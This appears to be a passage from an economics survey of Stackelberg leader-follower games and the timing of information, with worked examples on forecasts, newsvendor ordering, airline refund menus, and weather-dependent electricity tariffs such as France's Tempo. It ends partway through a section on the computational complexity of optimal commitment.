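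### A forecast before customers buy equipment

In the equipment example, customers bought their equipment before they knew whether the summer would be cool ($\theta=8$) or hot ($\theta=12$). Now let everyone learn $\theta$ first. A unit of equipment is still worth $q$ later, where $q$ is the power the customer will buy, but the customer now knows $q$ in advance. Setting $2k=q=\theta+k-p$ gives

$$k=\theta-p,\qquad q=2(\theta-p).$$

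Equipment purchases now follow the weather, so demand for power varies twice as much at a fixed price as it did before.

| Arrangement | Equipment, cool / hot | Price, cool / hot | Power bought, cool / hot | Supplier's expected profit, late / early news | Customer's expected payoff, late / early news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 3 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 14 | 50 / 50 | 27 / 29 |
| Weather-contingent price | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 8 / 12 | 51 / 52 | 25.5 / 26 |
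| Discretion | 2.67 / 4 | 5.33 / 8 | 5.33 / 8 | 45.44 / 46.22 | 11.61 / 11.56 |

Under the fixed price, the customer decides alone, as in Blackwell's theorem, and gains 2 from the early news. The supplier gains nothing, because it earns 5 per unit, average sales are still 10, and power costs nothing to generate. If generating $q$ units cost $0.1q^2$, the wider swings in sales would cost the supplier 1.2 at any fixed price, so it would prefer the customer not to have the forecast.

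The weather-contingent price is still 4 or 6, but the supplier now earns more from it. Customers buy more equipment when they expect a hot summer, so the supplier sells 12 units instead of 11 at the high price and 8 instead of 9 at the low one.

The forecast also raises the supplier's payoff under discretion, because customers have more equipment when the supplier's price is highest. Customers as a group do slightly worse. A customer who alone received the forecast would gain 0.5, but when all of them receive it, they buy more equipment for a hot summer, and the supplier responds by raising the hot-weather price from 7.67 to 8.

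For a general variance $\sigma^2$, small enough that customers buy some equipment in all weather, early news changes the supplier's expected profits to

$$\text{fixed price: }50,\qquad \text{discretion: }44.44+\frac{4\sigma^2}{9},\qquad \text{weather-contingent price: }50+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

With late news, the last two payoffs each grew by only $\sigma^2/4$. Early news therefore lowers the value of $\sigma^2$ above which discretion beats the fixed price from 22.2 to 12.5. If $\theta$ is 6 or 14, for instance, the supplier should choose the fixed price over discretion when the news comes late (50 against 48.44), but discretion over the fixed price when better forecasting brings the news early (51.56 against 50).

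A partial forecast gives the supplier part of the gain from early news. If it explains half of the variance in $\theta$, the supplier earns 51.5 with a contingent price, halfway between its earnings with late and early news.

Early news also makes the supplier's promises harder to keep. When customers know that the summer will be hot, they buy 6 units of equipment under the contingent rule, and the supplier could then gain 9 by breaking the rule, compared with 6.25 when the news came late. If reputation is the supplier's only reason to keep its word, it keeps the contingent rule only if a unit of profit next year is worth at least 0.61 today, up from 0.53 with late news. For the fixed price, the threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.84.

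### Orders based on old demand figures

News can also arrive too late to be fully useful. *Stochastic Stackelberg equilibria with applications to time-dependent newsvendor models* (Øksendal, Sandal and Ubøe, 2013) studies a manufacturer who leads by setting a wholesale price and a retailer who follows by choosing how much to order. Production takes time, so they fix the price and the order for time $t$ at time $t-\delta$, when both know demand only up to that moment. The retailer sells goods it cannot store, such as electricity or fresh food.

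Let $w$ be the wholesale price, $R$ the retail price and $S$ the scrap value of an unsold unit. An extra unit on order costs the retailer $w$ and brings in $R$ if it sells and $S$ if it does not. The retailer therefore orders up to the quantity $q$ at which

$$P\big(D_t\ge q\,\big|\,\text{demand up to }t-\delta\big)=\frac{w-S}{R-S}.$$

The left side is the chance that the last unit sells. At a higher wholesale price, the retailer needs this chance to be higher, so it orders less. The manufacturer knows this response and chooses $w$ to maximise $(w-M)\,q(w)$, where $M$ is the cost of making a unit.

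Demand in the main example drifts back towards a long-run average $\mu$ at speed $a$ while random shocks of size $s$ push it about. If the last known demand is $y$, the retailer orders

$$q(w)=ye^{-a\delta}+\mu\big(1-e^{-a\delta}\big)+s\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-2a\delta}}{2a}}\;G^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{w-S}{R-S}\Big),$$

where $G^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first two terms are the forecast, which leans less on $y$ as the delay grows. The square root, multiplied by $s$, is the forecast's standard error.

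Øksendal, Sandal and Ubøe (2014), in *Stackelberg equilibria in a continuous-time vertical contracting model with uncertain demand*, simulated 1,000 paths of demand over a sales period of 100 days, with $R=10$, $M=2$, $S=1$, $\mu=100$, $a=0.05$ and $s=12$. The last four columns of the table give the average profits from these simulations. The second and third columns follow from the formula when the last known demand is 100.

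| Delay in days | Wholesale price | Order | Manufacturer's profit | Retailer's profit | Both together | One firm owning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.46 | 82 | 61,356 | 4,073 | 65,429 | 77,766 |
| 7 | 8.43 | 75 | 48,592 | 9,438 | 58,030 | 74,838 |
| 30 | 7.77 | 75 | 43,225 | 11,882 | 55,106 | 72,794 |

If the delay fell from 30 days to 1, a single firm that owned both businesses would gain about 5,000, as expected from Blackwell's result. With separate owners, the manufacturer would gain 18,000 and the retailer would lose nearly 8,000.

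Uncertainty about demand protects the retailer from high prices. When the forecast is poor, the retailer risks being left with unsold goods, so it cuts its order sharply if the price rises. If the manufacturer raises the price from 8 to 9, the order falls by 17 units with a delay of 30 days but only by 5 with a delay of 1 day. Once the delay shrinks to zero, the retailer knows demand and orders exactly that amount at any price below 10, so the manufacturer charges almost 10 and keeps nearly all the profit.

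The retailer would do better if it could ignore recent figures. Øksendal and colleagues also simulated a retailer who always orders as if demand came from its long-run distribution, and a manufacturer who sets one fixed price for such a retailer. With a delay of 1 day, this retailer earns 12,729, three times as much as the one who uses recent figures. But at any given price, the retailer gains by using them, so a promise to ignore them would not be credible unless something enforced it.

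Whether the manufacturer needs the news also depends on how demand changes randomly. If demand follows a geometric Brownian motion with constant coefficients, random changes are proportional to the current level, so doubling today's demand doubles every possible future demand. The best wholesale price then does not depend on the latest demand figure, and the retailer orders a fixed fraction of that figure. The manufacturer can set one price in a contract for the whole period and lose nothing. If demand tends to return to an average, the best price depends on the last known demand. With a delay of 7 days, it is 7.49 if that demand is 50 and 8.92 if it is 150.

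Promises about later prices don't matter in these examples, because the retailer's order for one delivery date has no effect on later dates. Each delivery date is a separate one-period game.

The result depends on both sides having the news when they act. In *Who benefits from postponement in multi-period supply channel optimization?* (Azad Gholami, Sandal and Ubøe, 2024), the retailer waits until it knows each period's demand before choosing its order quantity and selling price. Waiting always helped the retailer in the paper's theorems and simulations, but it sometimes hurt the manufacturer. The retailer's control over its selling price probably matters. If the retail price were fixed at 10, a retailer who waited would again order exactly what it could sell, as long as the wholesale price was below 10, so the manufacturer could charge just under 10 and take almost all the profit.

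### News that only the follower sees

In the games so far, the leader could use the same news as the follower, at least by setting a rule that depends on it. The leader cannot do this with news that only the follower sees, such as whether a meeting abroad will go ahead, but it can offer a contract before that news arrives.

*Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) studies a seller whose customers learn in two stages. When they sign a contract, customers know only how likely they are to value the product highly. Later, they privately learn what it is worth to them. The seller offers a menu of contracts, each with an advance payment and a refund for customers who decide not to use the product. Customers reveal information about themselves twice, first by choosing a contract and then by deciding whether to claim the refund.

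Courty and Li's 1998 working version of *Sequential Screening* opens with an airline example. Half of the potential travellers are on holiday and value a ticket at 600 dollars for certain. The other half are business travellers, whose trips are equally likely to go ahead or not. They value a ticket at 1,000 dollars if the trip goes ahead and at nothing if it doesn't. Flying one more passenger costs the airline almost nothing.

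If the airline waits until travellers know their plans, its best price is 600. Three quarters of the travellers buy, so it earns 450 per potential traveller. A price of 1,000 would earn only 250.

Suppose the airline instead sells in advance and offers two tickets, one for 600 without a refund and one for 1,000 with a full refund. A business traveller expects the cheap ticket to be worth 500 and so avoids it. The expensive ticket costs nothing if the trip falls through and what the trip is worth if it goes ahead. Holidaymakers gain nothing from either ticket, and Courty and Li assume that they take the cheap one. Per potential traveller, the airline now earns 300 from holidaymakers and 250 from business travellers, a total of 550.

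That is an increase of 22 percent. The working version gives an average profit of almost 800 and an increase of one third, but those figures leave out the refunds. The same people fly in both cases, so the extra 100 comes entirely from business travellers, who would have gained 400 on each trip at the price of 600.

In this example, the airline leaves no traveller with a surplus. It has to leave business travellers a surplus if their trips go ahead four times in five. The cheap ticket is then worth 800 on average to a business traveller, who gains 200 by buying it at 600. The airline must match this gain, so it lowers the price of the refundable ticket to 750, which also leaves the business traveller with $0.8\times(1{,}000-750)=200$. It earns 600 per potential traveller, compared with 540 if it waited.

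If the airline could tell business travellers from holidaymakers, it would charge each business traveller 1,000 with a full refund and earn 700, even though it could not see whether the trip was going ahead. It therefore gives up 200 to each business traveller because of what the traveller knew at signing, and nothing extra because of what the traveller learns afterwards.

The terms of the cheap ticket keep this payment down. A ticket with refund $r$ is worth the average of whichever is larger, $r$ or the value of the trip. A refund on the cheap ticket would mostly benefit business travellers, who are not its intended buyers. With a refund of 100, the ticket would be worth 820 to a business traveller and still 600 to a holidaymaker, so the airline would have to leave each business traveller 220 instead of 200.

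This creates another inefficiency. People should travel only when the trip is worth more to them than the seat costs the airline, and a refund equal to that cost would ensure this. Courty and Li show that the best menu gives business travellers such a refund. If holidaymakers sometimes lose interest in their trip, the non-refundable ticket gives them no reason to give up the seat, so some fly even though the trip is worth less to them than it costs the airline. When seats are expensive to provide, the refund can instead be so high that some holidaymakers stay at home when it would be efficient for them to travel.

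Courty and Li also found that the best menu depends on how much customers initially know about their eventual valuations, and not on uncertainty that affects all customers alike. For example, it depends on what a household privately knows about how often it will be at home in July, which a supplier may have to pay for, but not on the chance of a heat wave that raises everyone's demand. Courty and Li's examples of such contracts include optional utility tariffs, hotel cancellation fees and telephone calling plans.

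Evidence from a real market suggests a smaller discount for early buyers than these examples might suggest. In *An Empirical Analysis of Sequential Screening*, Ghili used a pricing experiment at a low-cost airline in India to estimate how passengers' willingness to pay changes as they learn more. According to simulations based on these estimates, the airline should commit to a 10 percent discount on seat selection for passengers who buy it early.

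Sequential screening depends on commitment as much as on timing. If passengers expected the airline to cut fares just before departure, fewer would pay in advance. Passengers must also sign the contract before they know their plans, like the uninformed follower in the compliance example. The refund adds some flexibility, because the business traveller can still cancel the trip after signing.

### Unequal news that keeps arriving

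Private news arrives once in the airline example, but control theorists have also studied games in which each side receives its own news throughout. In *Leader-Follower Stochastic Differential Game with Asymmetric Information and Applications*, Shi, Wang and Xiong (2015) considered a follower who knows only part of what the leader knows. One of their motivating examples is a retailer who sees less of the randomness in demand than the manufacturer does.

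Neither player has to know more than the other overall. Shi, Wang and Xiong (2018), in *Stochastic Linear Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Game with Overlapping Information*, split the randomness into three independent sources. Only the follower sees the first, only the leader sees the second, and both see the third. In a weather example, the first might be the hail on a farmer's field, the second the state of the authority's pumps, and the third the public temperature record.

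Both players use *filtering*, which means replacing whatever they cannot see with their best estimate and updating it as news arrives. The follower bases its action on its estimate of the state. The leader has to predict that action, so it must estimate the follower's estimate. This second estimate can use only the news they share, because the three sources are independent, the leader doesn't know about the hail, and the follower doesn't know about the pumps.

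When the dynamics are linear and the payoffs quadratic, Shi and colleagues express both players' strategies through *Riccati equations*, which give the coefficients that turn estimates into actions. They could not show in general that these equations have a solution, but they proved that a unique one exists when the players' actions do not affect the size of the random shocks. They used it to solve a game between an employer and a worker with hidden savings.

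These models fix in advance which sources of randomness each player can use. A real retailer might infer from an unusually high wholesale price that the manufacturer had heard good news about demand. The follower in these models cannot, because its action may depend only on its own sources. The models therefore fit best when the leader's actions reveal little about its private news.

Vasal (2020), in *Stochastic Stackelberg games*, allows such inferences. A defender leads and an attacker follows, each with a private state that changes over time. Both see all past actions and use them to update shared beliefs about the private states. Vasal's solution requires the leader's strategy to remain optimal after every history, so it is closer to discretion than to a commitment that binds for the whole game. The players' actions can also influence the private states, so the states are not necessarily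 exogenous.

### When the follower's orders determine the news

A shop that sells out of a new product doesn't learn how much more it could have sold, so what it learns about demand depends on how much it stocked. A rain gauge, by contrast, gives the same reading however much water the farmer saves. In *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning*, Deligiannis, Scarsini and Venel (2026) studied a manufacturer and a retailer who both learn about demand from such sales figures. No action changes the demand itself, but the retailer's orders determine how much the two firms learn about it.

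In each period, the manufacturer sets a wholesale price, then the retailer orders. Unsold goods perish. Both firms see the sales, as they might through the data platforms that large retail chains share with suppliers. The contract does not bind the manufacturer to later prices, so the manufacturer, as leader, acts with discretion.

The main results concern demand that follows an exponential distribution with an unknown average. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, summarise what the firms believe. After each period $b$ rises by the amount sold, while $a$ rises by 1 only if some stock was left over, so that the firms saw demand in full. A higher $a$ means that they are more certain. The retailer's best order is

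$$q=b\left[\left(\frac{R+\Delta}{w}\right)^{1/a}-1\right],$$

or zero if this is negative. As before, $R$ is the retail price and $w$ the wholesale price. The new term $\Delta$ is the scaled value to the retailer of seeing demand in full once more.

For a retailer with no strategic supplier, $\Delta$ is positive. The retailer orders more than would maximize today's profit because a larger stock reveals more about demand. Earlier work on inventories had established this result, which applies Blackwell's principle that information is valuable. If the retailer faces a manufacturer who also learns, $\Delta$ may be negative.

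The manufacturer has a clear interest in learning. In the numerical examples, it charges less than a manufacturer who ignores the future would, except in the last period, when the two prices are the same. The lower price encourages larger orders, so the shop sells out less often. The difference in price is largest at the start of a long relationship, when the news will be useful for longest. In one example with 100 periods, a retail price of 1 and a production cost of 0.2, the manufacturer first charges 0.186 and loses money on every unit, while a manufacturer who ignored learning would charge about 0.45.

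Better information helps the retailer match its orders to demand, but it also removes the manufacturer's reason for keeping the price low. In examples with a production cost of 0.25, seeing demand in full one more time benefits the retailer if the relationship is short and harms it if the relationship is long, and the harm is greatest when the firms know least.

Production costs also matter, because they determine how much profit the manufacturer gives up when it lowers its price to gain information. Over 100 periods, Deligiannis and colleagues compared the retailer's first order with the order it would place at the same price if it ignored the future. When the production cost was 0.1 or 0.15, the retailer ordered less, in effect giving up immediate profit to keep information from both firms. At 0.3 there was almost no difference, and at 0.5 and 0.7 it ordered slightly more. In all five cases,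 the manufacturer's lower price more than offset any reduction by the retailer, and the total order was larger than if both firms had ignored the future.

Deligiannis and colleagues compare this to the *ratchet effect*, in which workers hold back because good results will raise their future targets. In the usual explanation, the worker knows something that the employer does not. Here, the two firms always have the same information, and both see the order. The retailer holds back only because of what the manufacturer will do with the news.

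These numerical examples use one family of demand distributions, so they do not show how often real retailers behave this way. They do suggest a use for commitment that does not arise with news about the weather. The retailer has a reason to slow down learning only because the manufacturer can raise its price once it knows more. A manufacturer that could commit to future prices that did not depend on sales figures would remove that reason, but it could no longer adjust its price to what it learned.

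## Electricity tariffs that depend on the weather

The cost of supplying electricity changes with the weather, because cold raises the demand for heating and calm air cuts the output of wind farms. Most households, however, pay a price that their supplier set long before. Several kinds of tariff bring the price closer to the cost, and they differ in how much the supplier fixes in advance.

| Tariff | Fixed in advance | What changes the price | Notice to customers |
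|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | One price for every unit | Nothing, until the next revision | Until the next revision |
| Time-of-use | A price for each block of hours | The clock and the calendar | The whole schedule |
| Critical-peak | The normal price, the number of events and often the event price | An announcement that demand or wholesale prices will be high | Usually a day |
| Wholesale-indexed | The formula that links the bill to the market | The wholesale price | A day or less |

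The first two tariffs are fixed plans. The other two are rules that depend on the weather, one with a limit and one without. Unlike the load-adaptive tariff of 1982, none of the four bases a household's price on its own past use.

The Kleinman Center's *How Can We Improve the Efficiency of Electricity Pricing Systems?* compares such designs using wholesale prices from seven American markets between 2000 and 2020. It measures how much of the gap between a flat average price and real-time pricing each design closes. Time-of-use schedules based on the previous three years' prices closed about 10 percent of the gap. Schedules that also varied by month did no better on average and often did worse than the flat price, because they reproduced chance patterns from earlier years, such as a run of cheap June weekends.

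With only twenty events a year, critical-peak pricing did about as well as a simple time-of-use schedule, provided that the price in each event followed the day-ahead market. It achieved little with one preset price for all events, because customers need to respond much more strongly when the wholesale price is $300 per megawatt-hour than when it is $100. Calling events at the last minute would make them more accurate but leave customers no time to react. A day's notice works less well in Texas, California and the central states, where wind and solar supply 20 to 30 percent of power and day-ahead prices poorly predict actual prices the next day.

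### France's Tempo tariff

Since 1998, the French utility EDF has offered households a tariff called Tempo. Each day is blue, white or red, and customers learn the colour the day before. *Annexe B1* (2026), a price schedule from the French energy regulator CRE, gives the prices from 1 August 2026 in euro cents per kilowatt-hour before tax.

| Colour | Days per year | 22:00 to 6:00 | 6:00 to 22:00 |
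|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 300 or 301 | 8.24 | 10.72 |
| White | 43 | 9.74 | 12.95 |
| Red | 22 | 10.40 | 57.73 |

Red days fall only on weekdays between 1 November and 31 March. Sundays are always blue. Including excise duty and 20 percent value-added tax, the highest price is about 73 cents.

The flat tariff for a small home is 13.61 cents per kilowatt-hour before tax. A household that used the same amount of power in every hour of the year would pay an average of 12.06 cents on Tempo. If it used twice as much on red days as on other days, as an electrically heated home might, the average would be 13.76 cents. Such a household gains from Tempo only if it cuts back on red days or moves some of its use to the night. Moving ten kilowatt-hours from day to night on a red day saves it €4.73.

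EDF chose the colours until 2014, when CRE gave the task to the grid operator, RTE. CRE wanted to revive such tariffs and let EDF's competitors offer them, according to its *Consultations publiques du 22 mai 2026 relatives aux évolutions de la méthode* (2026). The change also helped make the commitment credible, because RTE doesn't sell the power, unlike the supplier in the equipment example. RTE chooses the colours by a published method based on residual demand, roughly the demand left after wind and solar output.

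The red price doesn't depend on how cold the day is. French rules require at least one household tariff whose highest price is at least seven times its lowest, and CRE's *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l’énergie du 15 juillet 2026* (2026) applies this ratio to Tempo alone. Since the red price of 57.73 is almost exactly seven times the lowest price of 8.24, the rule probably determines the red price more than the cost of power on a particular red day does. A single preset price like this performed poorly in the American comparison. White days add a second level, but their daytime price is only about 2 cents above the blue one.

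Tempo also does not commit the supplier to its prices for long. A member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, objected to a revision in February 2026 that raised prices on days of all three colours, and added that Tempo bills had fallen by only 2 percent in 2025, while regulated tariffs in general had fallen by 15 percent. A household that has installed a wood stove so that it can turn off its radiators on red days is exposed to such revisions, much like the customers who bought equipment before the supplier set its price. In its consultation, CRE considers tying the gap between Tempo and the other tariffs to a stable, long-term value of reduced demand. That would protect these households from market swings, but not from a later change of method.

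### Deciding when to use a red day

Because RTE has only 22 red days, using one today means having one fewer for the rest of the winter. Suppose that $n$ eligible days remain, including today, and that the operator has $k$ red days left. Let $W_m(k)$ be the most it can expect to save by using $k$ red days over $m$ eligible days. If making today red saves $d$, the operator should do so when

$$d\ \ge\ W_{n-1}(k)-W_{n-1}(k-1).$$

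The right-hand side is the value of saving one more red day for later. This value depends on future weather, so the operator cannot call a red day whenever the temperature falls below a fixed threshold.

Suppose each eligible day is severe, cool or mild with equal probability, independently of other days. A red day saves 10 in severe weather and 3 in cool weather, but loses 1 in mild weather because it inconveniences households for no benefit. The operator must use all its red days before the season ends.

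Three eligible days remain, including today, which is cool. If the operator has one red day left, it can expect to save 6 by keeping it for the last two days, so it should wait. If it has two left, keeping both would save 8, and using one today would still leave an expected saving of 6 from the other. Keeping the second red day therefore adds only 2, so the operator should make today red. If it has three left, every remaining day must be red, even a mild one.

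The winter of 2025–26 ended much like that last case. RTE used 13 of the 22 red days on consecutive weekdays in March, although residual demand was not high. CRE says the aim was to use up the stock. The Connexion's *Why almost a million French households risk higher electricity bill in March* reported that temperatures were mostly above average for the season. Before that winter, red days had gone unused only once, when the pandemic began in early 2020.

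The rule that every red day must be used, whatever the weather, reduces the operator's expected savings. In the example, with two eligible days and two red days left, the operator can expect to save 8, compared with 8.67 if it could let red days lapse. But letting them lapse would reduce the supplier's income, which presumably helps to pay for the low price on blue days.

CRE has asked suppliers and customers whether RTE should set monthly limits on the number of red days. Limits would prevent too many red days falling in March, but they could also leave RTE with too few in a severe January. In a 2015 review, CRE opposed extra constraints on red days because they would make Tempo less effective. Suppliers asked at the time for a method that used temperature forecasts beyond the next day, which would help RTE decide whether to save red days for later. RTE replied that the existing method worked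 well enough without those forecasts.

### How households respond

CRE calls Tempo's winter flexibility important, but its discussion of the tariff includes no estimate of how much customers cut their use on red days. Comparing Tempo customers with other households would not show how much the tariff reduces use, because people who can easily cut back are more likely to choose it.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2014) studied 437 households in Connecticut, some of which faced price increases of 200 to 600 percent for a few hours at a time. Households that received only the price signal used 0 to 7 percent less electricity during these events than a control group. Those that also had a real-time display of their consumption used 8 to 22 percent less. The follower in the model knows exactly what each action costs, and the display brought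 households closer to knowing this.

France is running a larger, year-long trial, which CRE (2026) proposed to start in October 2026. EDF selected 6,600 customers at random from those with small connections and a flat rate. One group pays 27.99 cents between 18:00 and 20:00 on winter weekdays and 13.02 cents at other times. A second group pays a similar price on winter mornings and evenings, but only 4.45 cents in the middle of the day in summer. The third group stays on the flat rate for comparison. These are time-of-use prices, so the trial will not show how households react to a day's notice of bad weather.

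The trial may also understate the effect such prices would have in an ordinary tariff. Participants can leave at any time, and none will pay more over the year than they would have at the flat rate. A household that expects to exceed that limit effectively pays the flat price for every unit, so it has no financial reason to avoid the evening peak.

### The Texas storm of February 2021

Under a wholesale-indexed tariff, the supplier cannot exploit its customers after they have bought equipment, because the market sets the price. The tariff also passes all the risk of extreme weather on to the customer.

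In February 2021 a winter storm shut down many of Texas's power stations as demand for heating soared. The wholesale price stayed at its legal maximum of $9 per kilowatt-hour for several days, and households on indexed plans paid that price for any power they received. The Kleinman Center cites a *New York Times* headline about a man whose lights stayed on during the storm and who owed $16,752.

At that price, running a 1.5-kilowatt heater for a full day costs $324. At Tempo's current prices, running it for all 22 red days costs €332 before tax. Unlike a customer on an indexed plan without a cap, a Tempo customer can work out the worst case before winter begins, because they know the highest price and the number of days on which it can apply.

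The attorney general of Texas sued Griddy, a retailer that charged households the wholesale price plus a monthly fee. Griddy went bankrupt, and its bankruptcy plan released customers from their unpaid storm bills. In the same year, the state legislature banned retailers from selling wholesale-indexed plans to households. The ban protects households from high bills in the next storm, but it also removes the tariff that follows costs most closely in ordinary weather. Legislators could have capped the price or the number of expensive hours instead.

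France has moved more cautiously towards indexed prices. Its large suppliers must offer a tariff with dynamic prices. Until 30 June 2027, they can meet this duty with an offer that encourages customers to shift or reduce their use, even if it isn't closely indexed to the wholesale market, according to *Veille énergie* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fidal.

### A supplier, a dozen households and the sun

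*A Rolling Horizon Approach for a Bilevel Stochastic Pricing Problem* (Brotcorne, Lepaul and von Niederhäusern, 2021) presents a French model in which the supplier fixes its prices in advance and only the follower reacts to the weather. EDF, where Lepaul worked, provided the data.

The follower is a company that runs appliances for households. It has solar panels and a battery, and it can buy power from the supplier or from a competitor whose prices are given. Each of the 120 appliances needs a certain amount of energy within a certain period. Together they approximate the electric heating of a dozen homes over an autumn week, which the model divides into 336 half-hours. Delaying an appliance can save money but inconveniences the household.

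Solar output follows a *scenario tree*, a branching diagram of how the weather can unfold, with a probability on each branch. If scenario $\sigma$ has probability $P_\sigma$, the follower minimises

$$\sum_\sigma P_\sigma\sum_h\Big(p_h\,x_h^\sigma+\bar p_h\,\bar x_h^\sigma+I_h^\sigma\Big),$$

where $x$ and $\bar x$ are the amounts it buys from the supplier and the competitor in half-hour $h$, $p$ and $\bar p$ are their prices, and $I$ is the inconvenience. The supplier's prices are a fixed plan, so only the follower's decisions vary with the scenario. If two scenarios have been identical up to half-hour $h$, the follower must make the same decision in both, because it cannot foresee the sunshine.

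The supplier buys power on the wholesale market at prices that the model treats as known. It shifts demand towards the hours when power is cheap by lowering its own price in those hours enough to compensate customers for the delay.

Brotcorne and colleagues first solved the model for thirteen variants of the week, each with a single, known path of solar output. These results therefore show what the supplier gains from shaping its prices, but not the effect of uncertain weather.

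| Variant | Supplier's profit, reference case | Supplier's profit, optimised prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 34,173 | 34,677 | 1.47% |
| No battery | 34,261 | 34,373 | 0.33% |
| Higher wholesale prices at peak times | 33,240 | 34,324 | 3.26% |
| Delays cause no inconvenience | 34,173 | 35,754 | 4.63% |
| Half as much solar power again | 29,084 | 28,612 | −1.62% |

The first and last rows are difficult to interpret because the follower in the reference case does not respond optimally. In that case, the supplier charges the competitor's prices, and the follower runs every device at full power as soon as its period begins, which is convenient but misses opportunities to use solar power. In the optimised case, the follower also schedules its devices well, so the comparison combines the effects of different prices and better scheduling.

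That explains how better prices can appear to lower the supplier's profit. When solar power is plentiful, a follower that schedules its devices well buys less from the supplier. If the follower responded optimally in both cases, better prices could not lower the supplier's profit, since the supplier could charge the same prices as the competitor.

The largest gain, 4.63 percent, comes entirely from how the model breaks ties, not from better prices. It occurs when delays cause no inconvenience, in which case the supplier's best prices are the same as the competitor's, as in the reference case, and the follower's bill is also the same. The follower is indifferent between many schedules, and the model assumes that it picks the one that is best for the supplier.

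The solver also reached its twenty-minute time limit in twelve of the thirteen variants. In these, the best possible profit could be higher than the one it found by up to 0.3 to 1.9 percent, depending on the variant, a margin as large as many of the gains. The results suggest that the supplier could gain from shifting demand, but they don't establish how much.

### Freezing prices for longer

The second set of tests adds uncertain solar output, which has three possible levels in every half-hour. From one half-hour to the next, it stays at the same level with probability 0.4 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.3. The tree for the whole week would have about $10^{160}$ endpoints, so Brotcorne and colleagues used a *rolling horizon*. The supplier plans six hours ahead, then plans again after the next half-hour's weather occurs.

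Each time the supplier plans, it must leave prices for the near future unchanged. Brotcorne and colleagues tested freezes of up to ten half-hours, each on the same five random weeks. They expected shorter freezes to raise the supplier's profit by giving it more freedom, but found no consistent pattern. They suspect that the solver, which had 150 seconds for each step, often failed to find the best plan.

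Even with a perfect solver, shorter price freezes would not necessarily be better. A supplier that can change its prices every half-hour can respond to changes in sunshine, but it cannot promise the follower a low price later in the afternoon if it waits. This is the same trade-off between commitment and flexibility as in the equipment example, and these runs are too noisy to show which matters more.

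In all thirty runs, the supplier earned more than in the reference case, and usually more than when both sides knew the week's sunshine in advance. These higher earnings do not show that the supplier benefits from uncertainty, because the follower often responded badly in the rolling runs, sometimes with higher total costs than in the reference case. In some runs the follower used more solar power than the panels had produced, another sign that the solver had run out of time.

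Brotcorne and colleagues point out that the supplier's extra profit exceeded the follower's losses, so the supplier could refund the difference. They add that without a refund, no rational client would risk a higher bill to help its supplier earn more.

### When customers differ

The follower in this model schedules every device for a dozen households and adds up their bills. The total can fall even if some households pay more, and the model would not show this.

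Engelman Lado, Chen and Amin (2025), in *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?*, compare two kinds of household, rich and poor, when a flat price gives way to separate peak and off-peak prices. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the change in what a household gains from electricity is

$$\sum_t\Big(-\Delta_t\,d_t+\tfrac12\,s_t\,\Delta_t^2\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change in price in period $t$, $d_t$ is what the household used at the flat price, and $s_t$ is how much it cuts back for each cent of increase. The first term is the change in the bill if the household keeps its use the same, and the second is what it gains by adjusting.

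Suppose the price rises by 10 cents at the peak and falls by 2 cents off-peak, and a household uses 5 units at the peak and 20 off-peak. If the household cannot adjust its use, it loses 10 cents. If it can adjust its peak use by 0.1 units for each cent of price change, the loss falls to 5 cents. The same flexibility off-peak would save it only 0.2 cents, because the gain grows with the square of the price change.

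Flexibility therefore protects only households that can adjust their use when prices move most, and poorer households often cannot. Engelman Lado and colleagues cite research in Arizona in which low-income households let their homes get 4.7 to 7.5°F hotter than richer households did before turning on the air conditioning. Such households have little left to cut on a hot afternoon, and each dollar lost hurts them more. However, some earlier simulations found that poorer households with fairly even consumption through the day would gain from variable prices, even without changing their habits.

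Households also affect one another. When many of them can cut their use at the peak, the peak price rises less for everyone, including those who cannot. A supplier that designs its tariff for one average customer overlooks this effect, and also that customers may choose another tariff or ignore the one they have.

Both happen often in data from the Salt River Project, a public utility in Phoenix. Garcia-Osipenko, Kuminoff and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Second-best Menu Design*, followed about 8,000 of its households for five years. Among those that had chosen a time-of-use plan, 74 percent did not respond to price changes within the day, even increases of up to 400 percent. Some had probably joined because their usual pattern of use was already cheap under the plan. Households were also more likely to switch plans just after a large bill.

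The remaining households shifted a lot of their use, but Garcia-Osipenko and colleagues estimate that the time-of-use plans still made society worse off. Peak prices could be more than four times the full cost of power, including pollution. Customers went to considerable trouble to move their use between hours when power cost about the same to produce. Making the inattentive customers respond to these prices would have increased the loss.

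They estimate that moving all time-of-use customers to one plan with more accurate prices would benefit society by $38.90 per customer per year, but customers would lose $206.30. If customers could leave for a plan without time-of-use prices, many would, and about 40 percent of the benefit would disappear. If a utility has to let customers choose, a better plan would lengthen the peak period to 15:00–22:00 and set the off-peak price below cost to attract them. This would keep more than 80 percent of the benefit and leave customers better off on average, with low-income households gaining relative to richer ones.

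## Computing the optimal commitment

A game with two periods and two kinds of weather is small enough to solve by hand, but a real tariff covers hundreds of days. For larger games, computer scientists represent the game as a tree and study how quickly the amount of computation grows with the size of the tree. Operations researchers turn the game into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

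In a *game tree*, play starts at the root and follows one branch at a time until it reaches a leaf, which lists both players' payoffs. At each node along the way, the leader or the follower chooses the next branch, except at a *chance node*, where the weather determines it with known probabilities. The results below mostly concern games of perfect information, in which both players see all earlier moves and all the weather so far.

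An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. If a problem is *NP-hard*, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many packing, scheduling and routing problems. No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which is an open question.

*Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) presents the basic results, which come from Letchford's 2010 work with Vincent Conitzer. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) adds faster algorithms, approximations and commitments that include signals to the follower.

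| Chance nodes in the tree? | What the leader commits to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No | Actions, possibly chosen at random | Polynomial time |
| Yes | Actions, possibly chosen at random | NP-hard, but a fast approximation exists |
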